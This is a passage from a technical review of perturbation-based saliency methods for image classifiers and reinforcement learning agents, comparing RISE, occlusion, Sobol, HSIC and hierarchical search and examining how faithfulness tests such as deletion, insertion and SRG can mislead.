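Sakowicz changed the shape of the cells instead. His method, VRISE, scatters points over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest one, which produces a Voronoi mesh of irregular polygons. It uses many meshes, so their boundaries cut an object in different places, which reduces feature slicing. On the ImageNet validation images, VRISE modestly improved deletion and insertion results in every configuration. (Insertion, the reverse of deletion, restores the most salient pixels first, and a faster rise in the output gives a better score.) The gains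 were larger for images with several objects. But VRISE also changed the blur, so the cell shape may not account for all of the gains. Drawing irregular masks also takes longer than enlarging a grid, so better maps per query don't necessarily mean less computing time.

Sakowicz also removed masks that show the whole image or none of it, since neither kind gives information about location. On a 3-by-3 grid with p = 0.1, about 38% of random masks hide the whole image. With the usual RISE settings, a 7-by-7 grid and p = 0.5, such masks almost never occur, so removing them has no practical benefit.

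One of his solutions makes every mask show the same number of cells. This slightly changes what the averages measure, because showing one cell now means hiding another. In an additive model, D becomes the cell's weight minus the average weight of the other cells. If one of nine cells has a weight of 0.9 and the rest have a weight of 0, each irrelevant cell scores −0.11 instead of 0. The ranking of the cells stays the same, but a score of 0 no longer means that a cell has no effect.

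### Sobol indices measure variance

Fel and colleagues also changed the statistic. Sobol indices, which engineers use to study simulations, measure how much of the output's variance comes from each input. There are two common versions:

First-order index = Var(E[ f | Mᵢ ]) / Var(f)

Total index = E[ Var(f | all cells except i) ] / Var(f)

The first-order index measures how much the average output varies when cell i changes. The total index measures how much the output varies with cell i with all the other cells fixed, averaged over the states of those cells.

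Suppose the masks are binary with p = 0.5, and let Δ be the change in output from revealing cell i while the other cells stay as they are. D is the average of Δ. The numerator of the first-order index is D²/4, so this index adds no information to D and loses its sign. The numerator of the total index is the average of Δ², divided by 4, so positive and negative effects can't cancel.

In the four-cell picture, both indices are 0.57 for the face. Each paw has a first-order index of 0.14 and a total index of 0.29, which differ because the paw's effect depends on the other paw. A more extreme case is a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two cells is visible and 0 otherwise. Revealing a cell raises the output if the other cell is hidden and lowers it if the other is visible, so D is 0 even though the total index is 1, the maximum.

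To estimate the total index, the program queries the model with a masked image, changes the value of one cell in the mask, queries the model again and squares the difference in output. It repeats this for every cell in each of N starting masks. The full procedure takes N(d + 2) queries, where d is the number of cells, so 32 starting masks and 121 cells require 3,936 queries. This resembles repeating systematic occlusion on 32 partly hidden versions of the image. Most of the queries provide information about a single cell.

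Fel and colleagues found that the total index gave a better average deletion score than the first-order index on ResNet50V2, 0.121 against 0.170 (lower is better). They take this as evidence that interactions matter. But RISE, which also ignores Δ², scored 0.127 in the same test. Noise in the first-order estimates and the loss of the sign probably explain much of the gap between the two indices.

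The total index has no sign, so a region that lowers the class probability can get a high value. A signed version multiplies the index by the sign of the cell's occlusion score. It took about 5% longer than the unsigned version and located objects better in three of four tests on pictures that often contain several kinds of object. On ImageNet, it had worse deletion scores for all four networks.

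### HSIC compares whole distributions

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, replaced the variance with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC. It measures how strongly the output depends on whether a cell is visible. The calculation sorts the outputs into two groups, one for masks that keep the cell and one for masks that hide it, and compares the groups through the similarity of their members. Two equal outputs have a similarity of 1, which falls toward 0 as they move apart. For binary masks at p = 0.5, their definition reduces to:

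HSIC = [ K(kept, kept) + K(hidden, hidden) − 2 · K(kept, hidden) ] / 8

K is the average similarity between two outputs, taken either from the same group or from different groups. If both groups have the same distribution, the three terms cancel and HSIC is 0.

HSIC detects changes that leave the average unchanged. Suppose the output is always 0.5 when a cell is visible, but 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability when it is hidden. Both groups average 0.5, so D is 0, but HSIC is positive because hiding the cell makes the output vary. HSIC still misses the effect of two cells when the model returns 1 if exactly one of them is visible and 0 otherwise, because each cell's two groups contain the same mix of zeros and ones.

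Novello and colleagues can catch such cases with a second calculation, which reuses the same queries to isolate the interaction between two cells. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. They selected the photographs to illustrate the method. A 7-by-7 grid has 1,176 pairs of cells, so the highest pair score in any image will be partly due to chance, and a second batch of masks would be a sensible check.

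HSIC needs far fewer queries than Sobol indices because each query counts toward every cell. The HSIC experiments used 764 or 1,536 masks per image. But the same is true of D, and neither has the background offset that makes RISE noisy. The main comparison in the HSIC paper includes RISE but not D, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from HSIC itself.

### Searching from coarse to fine

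All of these methods query every part of the image. An adaptive search uses early results to choose which regions to cover next. If a single pixel matters in a 64-by-64 image, a program can cover each quarter of the image in turn, select the quarter that lowers the output when covered, and repeat the process within it. This finds the pixel in six rounds of four queries, or 24 in total, while covering every pixel in turn takes 4,096.

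Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, developed a version of this for saliency maps called Hierarchical Perturbation:

1. Cover the image with large, overlapping patches, one at a time. On a 224-by-224 image there are 49 of them, each a quarter of the image wide. The replacement value is the average color of the covered region.
2. Add each drop in output to the map at the patch's position, and ignore any rise.
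3. Find the value halfway between the lowest and highest scores on the map so far.
4. Halve the patch size, and cover only the places that reach this value.
5. Repeat until the patches reach the minimum size or no place qualifies.

The number of queries depends on how much of the image matters. A small object on an irrelevant background needs few queries, while an image in which everything matters equally needs a full sweep at every size. The rule in step 3 also leaves weaker evidence at low resolution. If the scores run from 0 to 0.6, a region with a score of 0.1 keeps that score, but the program never examines its details.

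Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss features whose combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the top half of the dog picture contains the face and one paw, and the bottom half contains the other paw and the grass. Covering the top lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.5. Covering the bottom changes nothing, because a paw is still visible above, so the search discards the bottom half. It then divides the top half and finds an effect only for the face. It assigns no importance to either paw, although hiding both would lower the output by 0.4. Smaller patches can't correct this, because the program never hides the two paws together.

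If both paws are in the same half, the first round hides them together, which causes a drop of 0.4. Hiding either paw alone in the second round has no effect, but the map keeps the earlier score. A coarse search can therefore detect backup evidence that ordinary occlusion misses, provided the duplicates are close together.

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2021) combines a hierarchy with Shapley values computed without sampling, which is practical when only a few regions are involved at a time. Four regions have 16 possible masks, including those that hide both paws, so duplicates in different regions each get a share of the credit. The paper reports better accuracy and shorter run times than other methods on synthetic, medical and ordinary images.

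Random masking can be adaptive too. Hatakeyama and colleagues describe IASSA, an extension of RISE that uses each map to adjust how it draws the next masks. Sakowicz mentions a version of GLAS that gradually removes the salient areas it has found, so that a second object can show up once the most prominent one is gone. If the keep probabilities change between rounds, the program has to reweight the masks before pooling them to estimate D.

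### Reported savings at unequal budgets

The published run times suggest large savings. In this table, each row compares a method with RISE on the same hardware, explaining a ResNet50 classifier. Novello and colleagues ran the tests of LIME, KernelSHAP and HSIC:

| Method | Queries | Seconds per map | RISE, seconds per map | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | not stated | 6.48 | 8.43 | 1.3 |
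| KernelSHAP | not stated | 4.10 | 8.43 | 2.1 |
| Sobol total index | 3,936 | 6.38 | 13.19 | 2.1 |
| HSIC, accurate setting | 1,536 | 1.67 | 8.43 | 5.1 |
| HSIC, efficient setting | 764 | 0.96 | 8.43 | 8.8 |
| Hierarchical Perturbation | varies by image | 0.94 | 25.87 | 27.5 |

Most of these speedups reflect how many queries the researchers gave each method. RISE would also be about ten times faster with 800 masks instead of 8,000. The deletion tests don't show how much worse its map would be, because they include no RISE maps made with so few masks.

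Using fewer queries often makes a method's results only slightly worse. The Sobol method's deletion score improved from 0.151 with 492 queries to 0.123 with 1,968, then stayed between 0.120 and 0.121 from 2,460 queries onward. Doubling the number of masks for HSIC improved its deletion score on ResNet50 only from 0.106 to 0.105.

Fel et al. and Novello et al. compare convergence at equal numbers of queries, but they compare each method with a long run of the same method. After 7,000 queries, the Sobol map had a rank correlation of 0.97 with its own 10,000-query map, while RISE reached only 0.73. Sobol masks come from a deterministic low-discrepancy sequence, so if both runs started at the same point, the longer run reused all the shorter run's masks, which would inflate the agreement. A method can also converge quickly to a map that explains the model badly.

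A fair test would give every method the same cells, replacement value and number of queries, and include random masking with the average output removed. Under the rule of thumb for additive models, two such maps on a 7-by-7 grid would correlate at about 0.94 with 764 masks each. If that holds for real classifiers, changing a few lines of code in ordinary random masking could achieve most of HSIC's reduction in queries, and regression could reduce the noise further without more queries.

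## Which method is more faithful on images, and how is that tested?

The deletion scores quoted for the Sobol and HSIC methods measure how well a map ranks the pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion score and its companion, the insertion score, to compare RISE with other methods. Deletion is a version of an older test called pixel flipping, which *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes as removing features from the most to the least relevant and tracking how the model's output changes.

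### Removing and restoring pixels in order

To compute a deletion score, a program does the following:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least salient.
2. Run the model on the complete image and record the output for the class that the map explains.
3. Replace the next batch of pixels with a constant value and run the model again.
4. Repeat until none of the original image is left.
5. Plot the output against the fraction of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

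A low deletion score is good because it means the output fell early. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the most salient pixels first, so a high score is good.

The four-cell dog picture shows how the scores work. The output is 0.9 for the whole picture, the face adds 0.4, and either paw is enough to add another 0.4. Random masking ranks the face first, then the paws, then the grass. Occlusion also ranks the face first, but it gives the paws and the grass the same score of 0, so the program has to break the tie arbitrarily. In this table it happens to put the grass second, and both tests use the same replacement value:

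| Test and order | 0 cells | 1 cell | 2 cells | 3 cells | 4 cells | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, random masking | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Deletion, occlusion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Insertion, random masking | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, occlusion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

Each area is the average height of the curve. In the first row, the heights between neighboring points are 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.40. Over all ways of breaking the tie, occlusion averages 0.47 for deletion and 0.67 for insertion.

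Random masking does better on both tests, even though every occlusion score is exact. Hiding one paw has no effect when the rest of the picture is visible, so occlusion correctly gives that paw a score of zero. But the tests remove or restore cells cumulatively, so a map does better if it ranks the paws above the grass.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose different replacement values for the two tests because any filling can add false evidence. For example, if an oval patch of pixels is restored onto a plain canvas, the classifier may classify it as a balloon. They used a blurred canvas for insertion because it has no sharp edges. For deletion, they set the removed pixels to a constant because they found blur too weak. A good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings and the coarse detail that remains.

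### The 2018 ImageNet comparison

Petsiuk and colleagues ran both tests on the ImageNet validation images in 2018. They called systematic occlusion "sliding window":

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
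| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

RISE came first in all four columns and the sliding window came last. Sampling noise can't explain the difference between them. RISE's deletion score on VGG16 had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs, and the sliding window was 0.0178 behind. RISE's 0.0034 lead over LIME in the same column is much less certain.

The comparison still doesn't show that random masking is better in general. RISE used about 9 to 18 times as many queries as the sliding window. The paper also reports only one sliding-window setting, with a 64-by-64 patch that covers four times the area of a RISE cell, so the sliding window tested the image more coarsely. A smaller patch might have scored better or worse.

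### Why a human-drawn box is not the answer key

Petsiuk and colleagues also used the pointing game, an earlier test that relies on human labels. A map scores a hit if its most salient pixel lies inside a box a person drew around the object. The final score is the share of hits, averaged over object categories.

On VGG16, RISE had the highest accuracy on two collections of labeled photographs. It scored 87.3% on PASCAL VOC and 50.7% on MSCOCO, while the best white-box method on each scored 80.0% and 49.6%. On ResNet50, a white-box method called class activation mapping beat RISE by 90.6% to 88.9% on PASCAL VOC and by 58.4% to 55.6% on MSCOCO. RISE was the only black-box method in the test, so these figures don't show how it compares with occlusion.

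The pointing game scores only the map's most salient pixel. A large bounding box also makes it easy to score a hit by luck. More importantly, a map can score a hit by finding the object even if the model relied on something else, such as the road under a car.

Jia, Zhao and Li found a clear case of this in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026). They trained four networks to detect damaged products in photographs and compared each network's saliency maps with hand-marked defects, dividing the area shared by the map and the marked defect by the total area the two cover. Among the maps made from the networks' own internals, those for ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, matched the defects best, scoring 0.244 compared with 0.141 for the runner-up. The same maps had the worst deletion score of the four, 0.770, so by that test they were the worst guide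 to what the model used.

### A test that resembles the method it judges

Deletion and insertion need no human labels, but they test the model on heavily masked images, much as RISE does. Halfway along a deletion curve, half of the image is missing, as in an average random mask at p = 0.5, and the second half of the curve uses images with even less left. An occlusion map estimates the effect of removing one region from an otherwise complete image, which only the start of the deletion curve tests.

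Another score favors systematic occlusion instead. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) examined a measure from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that changes one pixel at a time and correlates each pixel's saliency with the resulting drop in output. An occlusion map made with a one-pixel patch and the same replacement value would score 1, the maximum, because its values would be the same drops that the test measures. The choice of test can therefore determine which method scores higher.

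Brunke and colleagues offer one reply to the charge of circularity. They compared RISE with Grad-CAM on a flamingo example, running the deletion test once with a blurred copy of the image as the replacement and once with the constant that RISE had used to make its map. RISE beat Grad-CAM with the blur and lost with the constant, the opposite of what we would expect if sharing a replacement value gave RISE an unfair advantage.

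This is useful evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it comes from a single example. Both versions of the test also still resemble random masking, because they remove many regions at once. A map meant to show the effect of changing one region should be tested by changing one region at a time.

### Images the model has never seen

In deletion tests, as in random masking, the output may fall because the image looks unnatural rather than because useful information is gone. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared saliency methods, with random noise as a control, and concluded that both causes contribute to the fall. Deleting isolated pixels contributes to this problem, since a map that scatters its highest scores across the image leaves a pattern of holes unlike anything in a photograph.

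More natural replacement values reduce this effect. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* fills removed pixels by inpainting, which extends the surrounding picture into the gap. The method Integrated Gradients still produced a very steep initial fall followed by a plateau. The review links this to adversarial examples, images in which small changes cause a wrong answer, and notes that occlusion didn't encounter them.

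RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, addresses the problem by making damaged images familiar. As Tomsett and colleagues explain, it works in three steps:

1. Make a saliency map for every training image.
2. Replace the most salient pixels in each image.
3. Train a new model of the same design on the altered images and measure how much accuracy it loses.

A large loss suggests that the maps highlight important pixels. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) report that several saliency methods did little better than random rankings on this test.

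Retraining has its own weakness, because the new model can learn to use evidence that the original model ignored. If a classifier relies only on a dog's face, a perfect map marks the face. But after the face is removed from the images, a retrained classifier may learn to recognize dogs by their paws and lose little accuracy, which makes the perfect map look bad.

ROAR can't judge a single map either, and it requires the training data. Combining it with random masking also takes a lot of computation. Using 8,000 masks per image on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, would take 400 million queries before any retraining began.

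ROAD (Remove and Debias) keeps the original model and tries to make the altered images look more natural. It estimates each removed pixel from its neighbors and adds a little noise. Rong, Leemann and colleagues developed it in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* because existing tests gave conflicting rankings and could require too much computation. As with the blur that Petsiuk's team used, a more natural-looking replacement may preserve some of the information that the test was meant to remove.

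### When the replacement value changes the ranking

The replacement value affects the maps as well as the tests. Brunke and colleagues made RISE maps of the same photographs with black, gray, white, blurred and average-color replacements, using 16,384 masks per map. In one photograph of a bird, RISE highlighted the left wing with one replacement value and the feet with another. In a photograph of people, the number of people it highlighted changed with the replacement value.

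A replacement can also hide too little. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) tested eight ways of coloring hidden segments. Filling each segment with its own average color hid less from the model than filling them all with any single color. The problem grew with the number of segments, because small segments are often nearly uniform in color already. Hierarchical Perturbation, which fills each patch with its average color, may therefore miss some effects when its patches become small.

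Tomsett and colleagues measured how far such choices affect the tests. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and compared four saliency methods that use the network's internals. As a control, they included an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the network. They replaced up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, one at a time, with either the average color or random colors.

When the most salient pixels were removed first, the best method depended on what replaced them. Gradient times input did best with the average color, and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, did best with random colors. When the least salient pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best. Removing the least salient pixels first favors maps that give flat areas low scores, because filling a patch of plain sky with the average color removes little information that the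 model uses.

The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured agreement across images with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. Average scores over 10,000 images were very precise, but they poorly predicted which method would do best on the next image.

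The experiment used one small network and tested neither RISE nor occlusion. Tomsett and colleagues present it as proof that such tests can be unreliable, not that they always are. In *Classification Metrics*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) have since proposed a way to check the reliability of tests on ImageNet that also borrows from psychological testing.

Brunke and colleagues found similar reversals between RISE and Grad-CAM on ResNet50, and concluded that current masking methods should not be used in practice. That conclusion goes further than their evidence on rankings, which consists of individual examples. They don't report how often changing the replacement value reverses the ranking.

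Smaller details of the test also matter. Brunke and colleagues point out that deletion scores aren't normalized. An image that starts with a class probability of 0.9 can fall further than one that starts at 0.4, so it counts for more in an average. Dividing each curve by its starting value would fix this. The number of steps also varies, from 20 in the industrial audit to 50,176 when Brunke's team removed one pixel at a time.

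Noise in a map can also affect its score. Brunke and colleagues made three RISE maps of each of 1,000 images, with 32,768 masks per map, and considered the three maps similar enough for only 389 images. They set the limit at the most common distance between maps, so many images were bound to fail. One was a photograph of several goldfish. At p = 0.5, nearly every mask left a fish visible, so the model's output stayed high and the map was mostly noise. The maps agreed when p was lowered to 0.1.

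### Randomizing the model's parameters

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different kind of check, now called the Model Parameter Randomisation Test, which would have caught the edge detector immediately. A tester makes a saliency map, replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, and makes the map again. If the two maps look alike, the method isn't showing what the model learned.

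The check needs access to the weights, so an outside user can't run it on a black-box service, though a developer can run it on a similar model. Unlike an edge detector, occlusion and RISE both depend on the model's outputs, which gives them an advantage, but a careless comparison can still mislead.

If the randomized model returns almost the same output for every masked image, its RISE map mostly shows how often each cell happened to be visible. If the trained model also reacts weakly to masking and the program reuses the same masks, its map contains the same pattern, so the two maps will look alike because of the masks. Drawing new masks or subtracting the average output first avoids this.

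*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) addresses other weaknesses of the check. Its Smooth version uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise, and its Efficient version avoids measuring the similarity of two maps because that measurement can introduce a bias. Passing either version is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change whenever the model changes and still rank the pixels badly.

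### Combining both orders of removal

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, looked for a ranking that doesn't depend on the replacement value. In their example with three white-box methods, Integrated Gradients ranked first when the test removed the most salient regions first and filled them with pieces of other training images. It ranked last when the test used realistic fillings from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Both results reversed when the test removed the least salient regions first.

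Their solution is to use both orders and subtract one score from the other:

symmetric relevance gain (SRG) = area with least salient removed first − area with most salient removed first

The first area is the insertion score if both tests use the same replacement value, because removing the least salient pixels first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order. The second area is the deletion score. In the dog picture, SRG is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 for random masking and 0.20 for occlusion, averaged over the ties.

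A random order has an expected SRG of 0, whatever the replacement value. In the dog picture, its deletion and insertion scores both average 0.58. A replacement that hides less from the model would raise both averages, but SRG subtracts one score from the other, so the increases would cancel. Blücher and colleagues report that SRG ranked the methods consistently across 40 ways of removing regions. The ranking could still be wrong, but researchers can't change which method comes first by choosing a particular replacement color.

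They also measured how much each choice affects the test by removing random regions and recording how much of the original class's probability remained. The replacement value mattered most, with a typical variation of 0.188, followed by the number of regions (0.074), the choice of model (0.055) and the shape of the regions (0.037).

Two models with the same design can respond differently to masking if they were trained differently. Blücher and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet50. The one trained with a more elaborate procedure, which altered the training images in many ways, confidently recognized objects in heavily masked pictures, while the standard version did not. A black-box user can run this check before trusting a RISE map, because removing random regions requires only queries. If the model stays confident, it may cope well with missing parts, or the replacement may not be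 hiding them properly.

### A comparison at nearly equal budgets

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based*, come closest to a fair comparison of the two methods. They split masking methods into separate choices, such as how to divide the image, which masks to use and how to compute the scores, and tested more than 300 combinations. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, and divided each photograph into about 49 segments. These are their average SRG results, where higher is better:

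| Masks | Scoring | Queries | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one segment at a time (occlusion) | Any | Up to 50 | 13.3% |
| Show one segment at a time | Any | Up to 50 | 14.9% |
| Random | RISE average | 50 | 16.0% |
| Random | RISE average | 400 | 22.9% |
| Random | RISE average | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6% |
| Random | Linear regression | 50 | 6.8% |
| Random | Linear regression | 400 | 24.1% |
| Random | Linear regression | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.8% |

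With about 50 queries each, random masking beat occlusion by 2.7 percentage points. With thousands of masks, its lead grew to 12.3 points, so more than three quarters of that lead came from the extra queries. If the same pattern held in 2018, much of RISE's advantage over the sliding window may have come from using more queries.

The result at 50 queries is surprising, because a random-masking map with so few masks is very noisy, while an occlusion map on the same segments is exact. The likely explanation is that SRG removes many segments together, so a rough estimate of how segments behave in combination can rank them better than an exact measurement of each one alone.

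The regression results agree with the theory. With 50 queries, regression has to estimate about 50 unknowns, so it fits the noise. With 400, it beats plain averaging and comes within two points of what either method achieves with thousands. Pihlgren and Främling calculated RISE's scores by averaging the outputs of the masks that kept each segment, which removes the noise from uneven coverage, so the original formula would probably have done worse at 50 queries.

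The published averages combine three networks and several ways of dividing the image, so the ranking of the methods could differ in a particular case. Occlusion also used at most 50 queries, because the tests hid each segment only once. With 400 queries, a user could slide a smaller patch across the image or combine several patch sizes. The two methods still don't seem to have been compared using equal numbers of queries in the hundreds or thousands.

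### Faithfulness tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has focused on the tests and adds little to the direct comparison with occlusion. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different tests and reporting where their results conflict. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to produce maps that score well on ten faithfulness measures, and it achieved the best overall result on them.

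A high faithfulness score is weaker evidence when the method was trained to achieve it. The proof behind *DeepFaith* also assumes that a single set of saliency scores can be the best for every choice of removed regions. Such a set may not exist when the effect of removing one region depends on which others are removed.

The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues shows how a bad replacement value can make a test useless. They compared seven white-box methods on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. With a black replacement darker than anything in the real scans, the methods' deletion scores ranged from 0.346 to 0.358 and a random order scored 0.355, so the test could barely distinguish the methods from chance.

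Poolpol and colleagues then used attention masking, which makes the transformer skip the removed patches. The random order now scored 0.512 and the two best methods 0.336. Attention masking separates them much more clearly, but it requires access to the model's internals. The two leading methods were always within 0.01 of each other and their confidence intervals overlapped, although the researchers emphasize that the replacement also changed the ranking. The model was right only 57% of the time, and the study included neither RISE nor occlusion.

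Jia and colleagues used RISE as a control in their industrial audit to check whether differences in deletion scores came from the networks or from the explanation methods. Their main test used wafer maps, small images that show which chips on a silicon wafer are faulty. The deletion scores ranged from 0.221 to 0.544 with a white-box method suited to each network, but only from 0.091 to 0.130 with RISE, using 4,000 masks. Most of the original differences therefore came from the explanation methods.

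RISE may have had an advantage here, because both its masks and the deletion test set hidden pixels to zero. When Jia and colleagues repeated the test with blur instead of zeros, the order of the white-box results changed completely, and the best result became the second worst. They didn't test RISE with blur, so its lead may also depend on the replacement value.

RISE did much worse on the photographs of damaged products. Subtracting the published deletion scores from the insertion scores gives an SRG for each network:

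| Network | White-box deletion | RISE deletion | White-box SRG | RISE SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 + CBAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.433 | 0.019 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.400 | 0.218 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.273 | −0.001 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.085 | 0.136 |

For two of the four networks, RISE ranked the pixels about as well as a random order would. Finer grids didn't reliably help. One possible reason, which the audit doesn't test, is that a masked region can look like damage. A model trained to detect damage might then classify the product as defective whichever part was hidden, so its output would barely change from one random mask to the next, leaving RISE little to measure.

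## How is masking adapted to explain an agent's action?

An agent's Q-value reflects both how good the state is and how good the action is, so a saliency map of the Q-value may not explain why the agent chose that action.

The choice of action may also hardly matter. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of Enduro, a driving game in which steering left or right matters only when a collision is near. If two actions have Q-values of 3.00 and 2.99, almost any change to the frame can reverse the choice. A heat map can make this trivial preference look as important as a swerve to avoid a collision, so printing the Q-values next to the map helps.

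Many agents also use information from earlier frames. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going. Some agents receive the last few frames together, and others have a memory that the network updates at every step. Hiding the ball in the current frame doesn't remove the information about it that the agent has from earlier frames.

### Blurring part of the current frame

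Greydanus and colleagues were among the first to design a masking method for agents. They replace part of the frame with a blurred copy. The mask blends in the blur around one point, at full strength at the center, about 61% five pixels away and 14% ten pixels away. They describe this as adding uncertainty about location. For example, blurring the ball in Pong spreads out its pixels, so the agent can still tell that there is a ball but not exactly where it is.

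The method centers the blur on every fifth pixel in turn, so it is a form of systematic occlusion with soft, overlapping patches. The score comes from the policy logits, the raw numbers that the network converts into action probabilities. If z(a) is the logit of action a for the original frame and z'(a) is its logit for the blurred one, the score is:

S = ½ · Σ (z(a) − z'(a))², summed over all actions

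The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Greydanus and colleagues compared logits instead of probabilities because this gave sharper maps.

The score measures how much the blur changed the logits, but not which action it affected or in which direction. The score can also be high when the policy hasn't changed. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the action probabilities the same, but with three actions, a shift of 2 gives a score of 6. Subtracting the average from each set of logits before comparing them would prevent this.

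A separate value map shows half the squared change in the agent's estimate of the state value. It often differs from the policy map. In Space Invaders, the policy map first marked an alien as the agent began to aim at it, and the value map marked the target later, when a reward was close. In Breakout, the value map showed fairly little saliency until the agent began to tunnel through the brick wall. Within 20 frames it marked the far left of the wall, and it kept doing so for the next 70.

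*Dueling Network Architectures* shows a similar split in Enduro, using gradients instead of masks. The state-value map marked the road, the score, and the horizon, where new cars appear that affect how the race will go. The advantage map marked very little when the road ahead was empty, but it marked a car directly in front of the agent, which affects how the agent should steer now. These examples illustrate the difference, but they come from only two moments in one game.

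### What the agent remembers

Greydanus and colleagues alter only the current frame, so their map shows what new information the agent takes from that frame, which may be much less than all the information it uses. If the agent's memory already holds the ball's position and speed, blurring the ball for one frame may have little effect, and the ball will then appear dark on the map even though the agent depends on it.

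They also ran a preliminary test of the memory itself, shrinking the numbers stored in it by 1% and measuring the change in the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They caution that the policy might be most sensitive to any change at that moment. The test also gives a single number for the whole memory, so it can't show which earlier frame or object mattered.

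A quick check is to hide the entire current frame, keep the agent's memory, and see whether the agent still prefers the same action. If it does, a map of the current frame can't explain much of the choice. The check takes one query if the program can save and restore the memory.

Some agents receive several frames at once, typically four for a deep Q-network, so a mask can cover one frame or several. Hiding the ball only in the latest frame tests whether its newest position matters, because the other three still show the ball and its direction, while hiding it in all four tests whether the ball matters at all. The two maps can look quite different, so anyone publishing a map should state which frames the mask covered.

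### Removing one object at a time

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, hid whole objects instead of patches. Their program finds the objects by template matching, which slides a small picture of each object, such as a ghost from Ms. Pac-Man, across the frame and looks for close matches. It then paints over one object with the background color and runs the agent again. With s for the original state, s' for the state without the object and a for the action that the agent chose in s, the score is:

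S = Q(s, a) − Q(s', a)

This method measures how much a Q-value drops when an object is removed, just as systematic occlusion measures the drop in a model's output when a patch is covered. Unlike a squared change, the drop can be positive or negative. Iyer and colleagues call an object "good" if removing it lowers the Q-value and "bad" if removing it raises the Q-value.

The number of queries depends on the number of objects, not the size of the frame. Iyer and colleagues put it at 2k for k objects, but k + 1 is enough because every comparison can reuse the same run on the original frame. The maps are also easier to read than maps of blurred patches. However, someone has to supply the templates, and the map can't mark anything without one. If an agent relies on a wall or a flickering pixel in the corner, the map would still show only ghosts and pellets.

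Changes other than removing an object can also be informative. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) used a strategy game whose agent estimated a separate Q-value for each type of reward, such as damage to enemies. The researchers removed tanks, turned friends into enemies, and changed objects' health by 30%, then produced a map for each combination of action and reward type. These maps can show that a tank matters because it threatens a city, rather than because destroying it would earn points. A map of the total Q-value would not distinguish between these reasons.

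The saliency maps for each reward type were scaled by the highest value found in 16,855 episodes of play, which keeps weak and strong effects distinguishable.

### How SARFA focuses on the chosen action

Puri and colleagues argue that both earlier scores mark things that have nothing to do with the chosen action. In the Stockfish position from the first section, both mark White's queen, although it has no part in the trap. Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), replaces the score, can work with any kind of mask, and needs only the agent's Q-values.

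For each masked state, it takes four steps:

1. **Convert the Q-values into shares.** A softmax over the Q-values gives each action a share between 0 and 1. Let P be the share of the chosen action in the original state and P' its share in the masked state.
2. **Measure the drop in the chosen action's share,** Δp = P − P'. Puri and colleagues call this specificity. If masking changes all the Q-values equally, the shares stay the same and Δp is 0.
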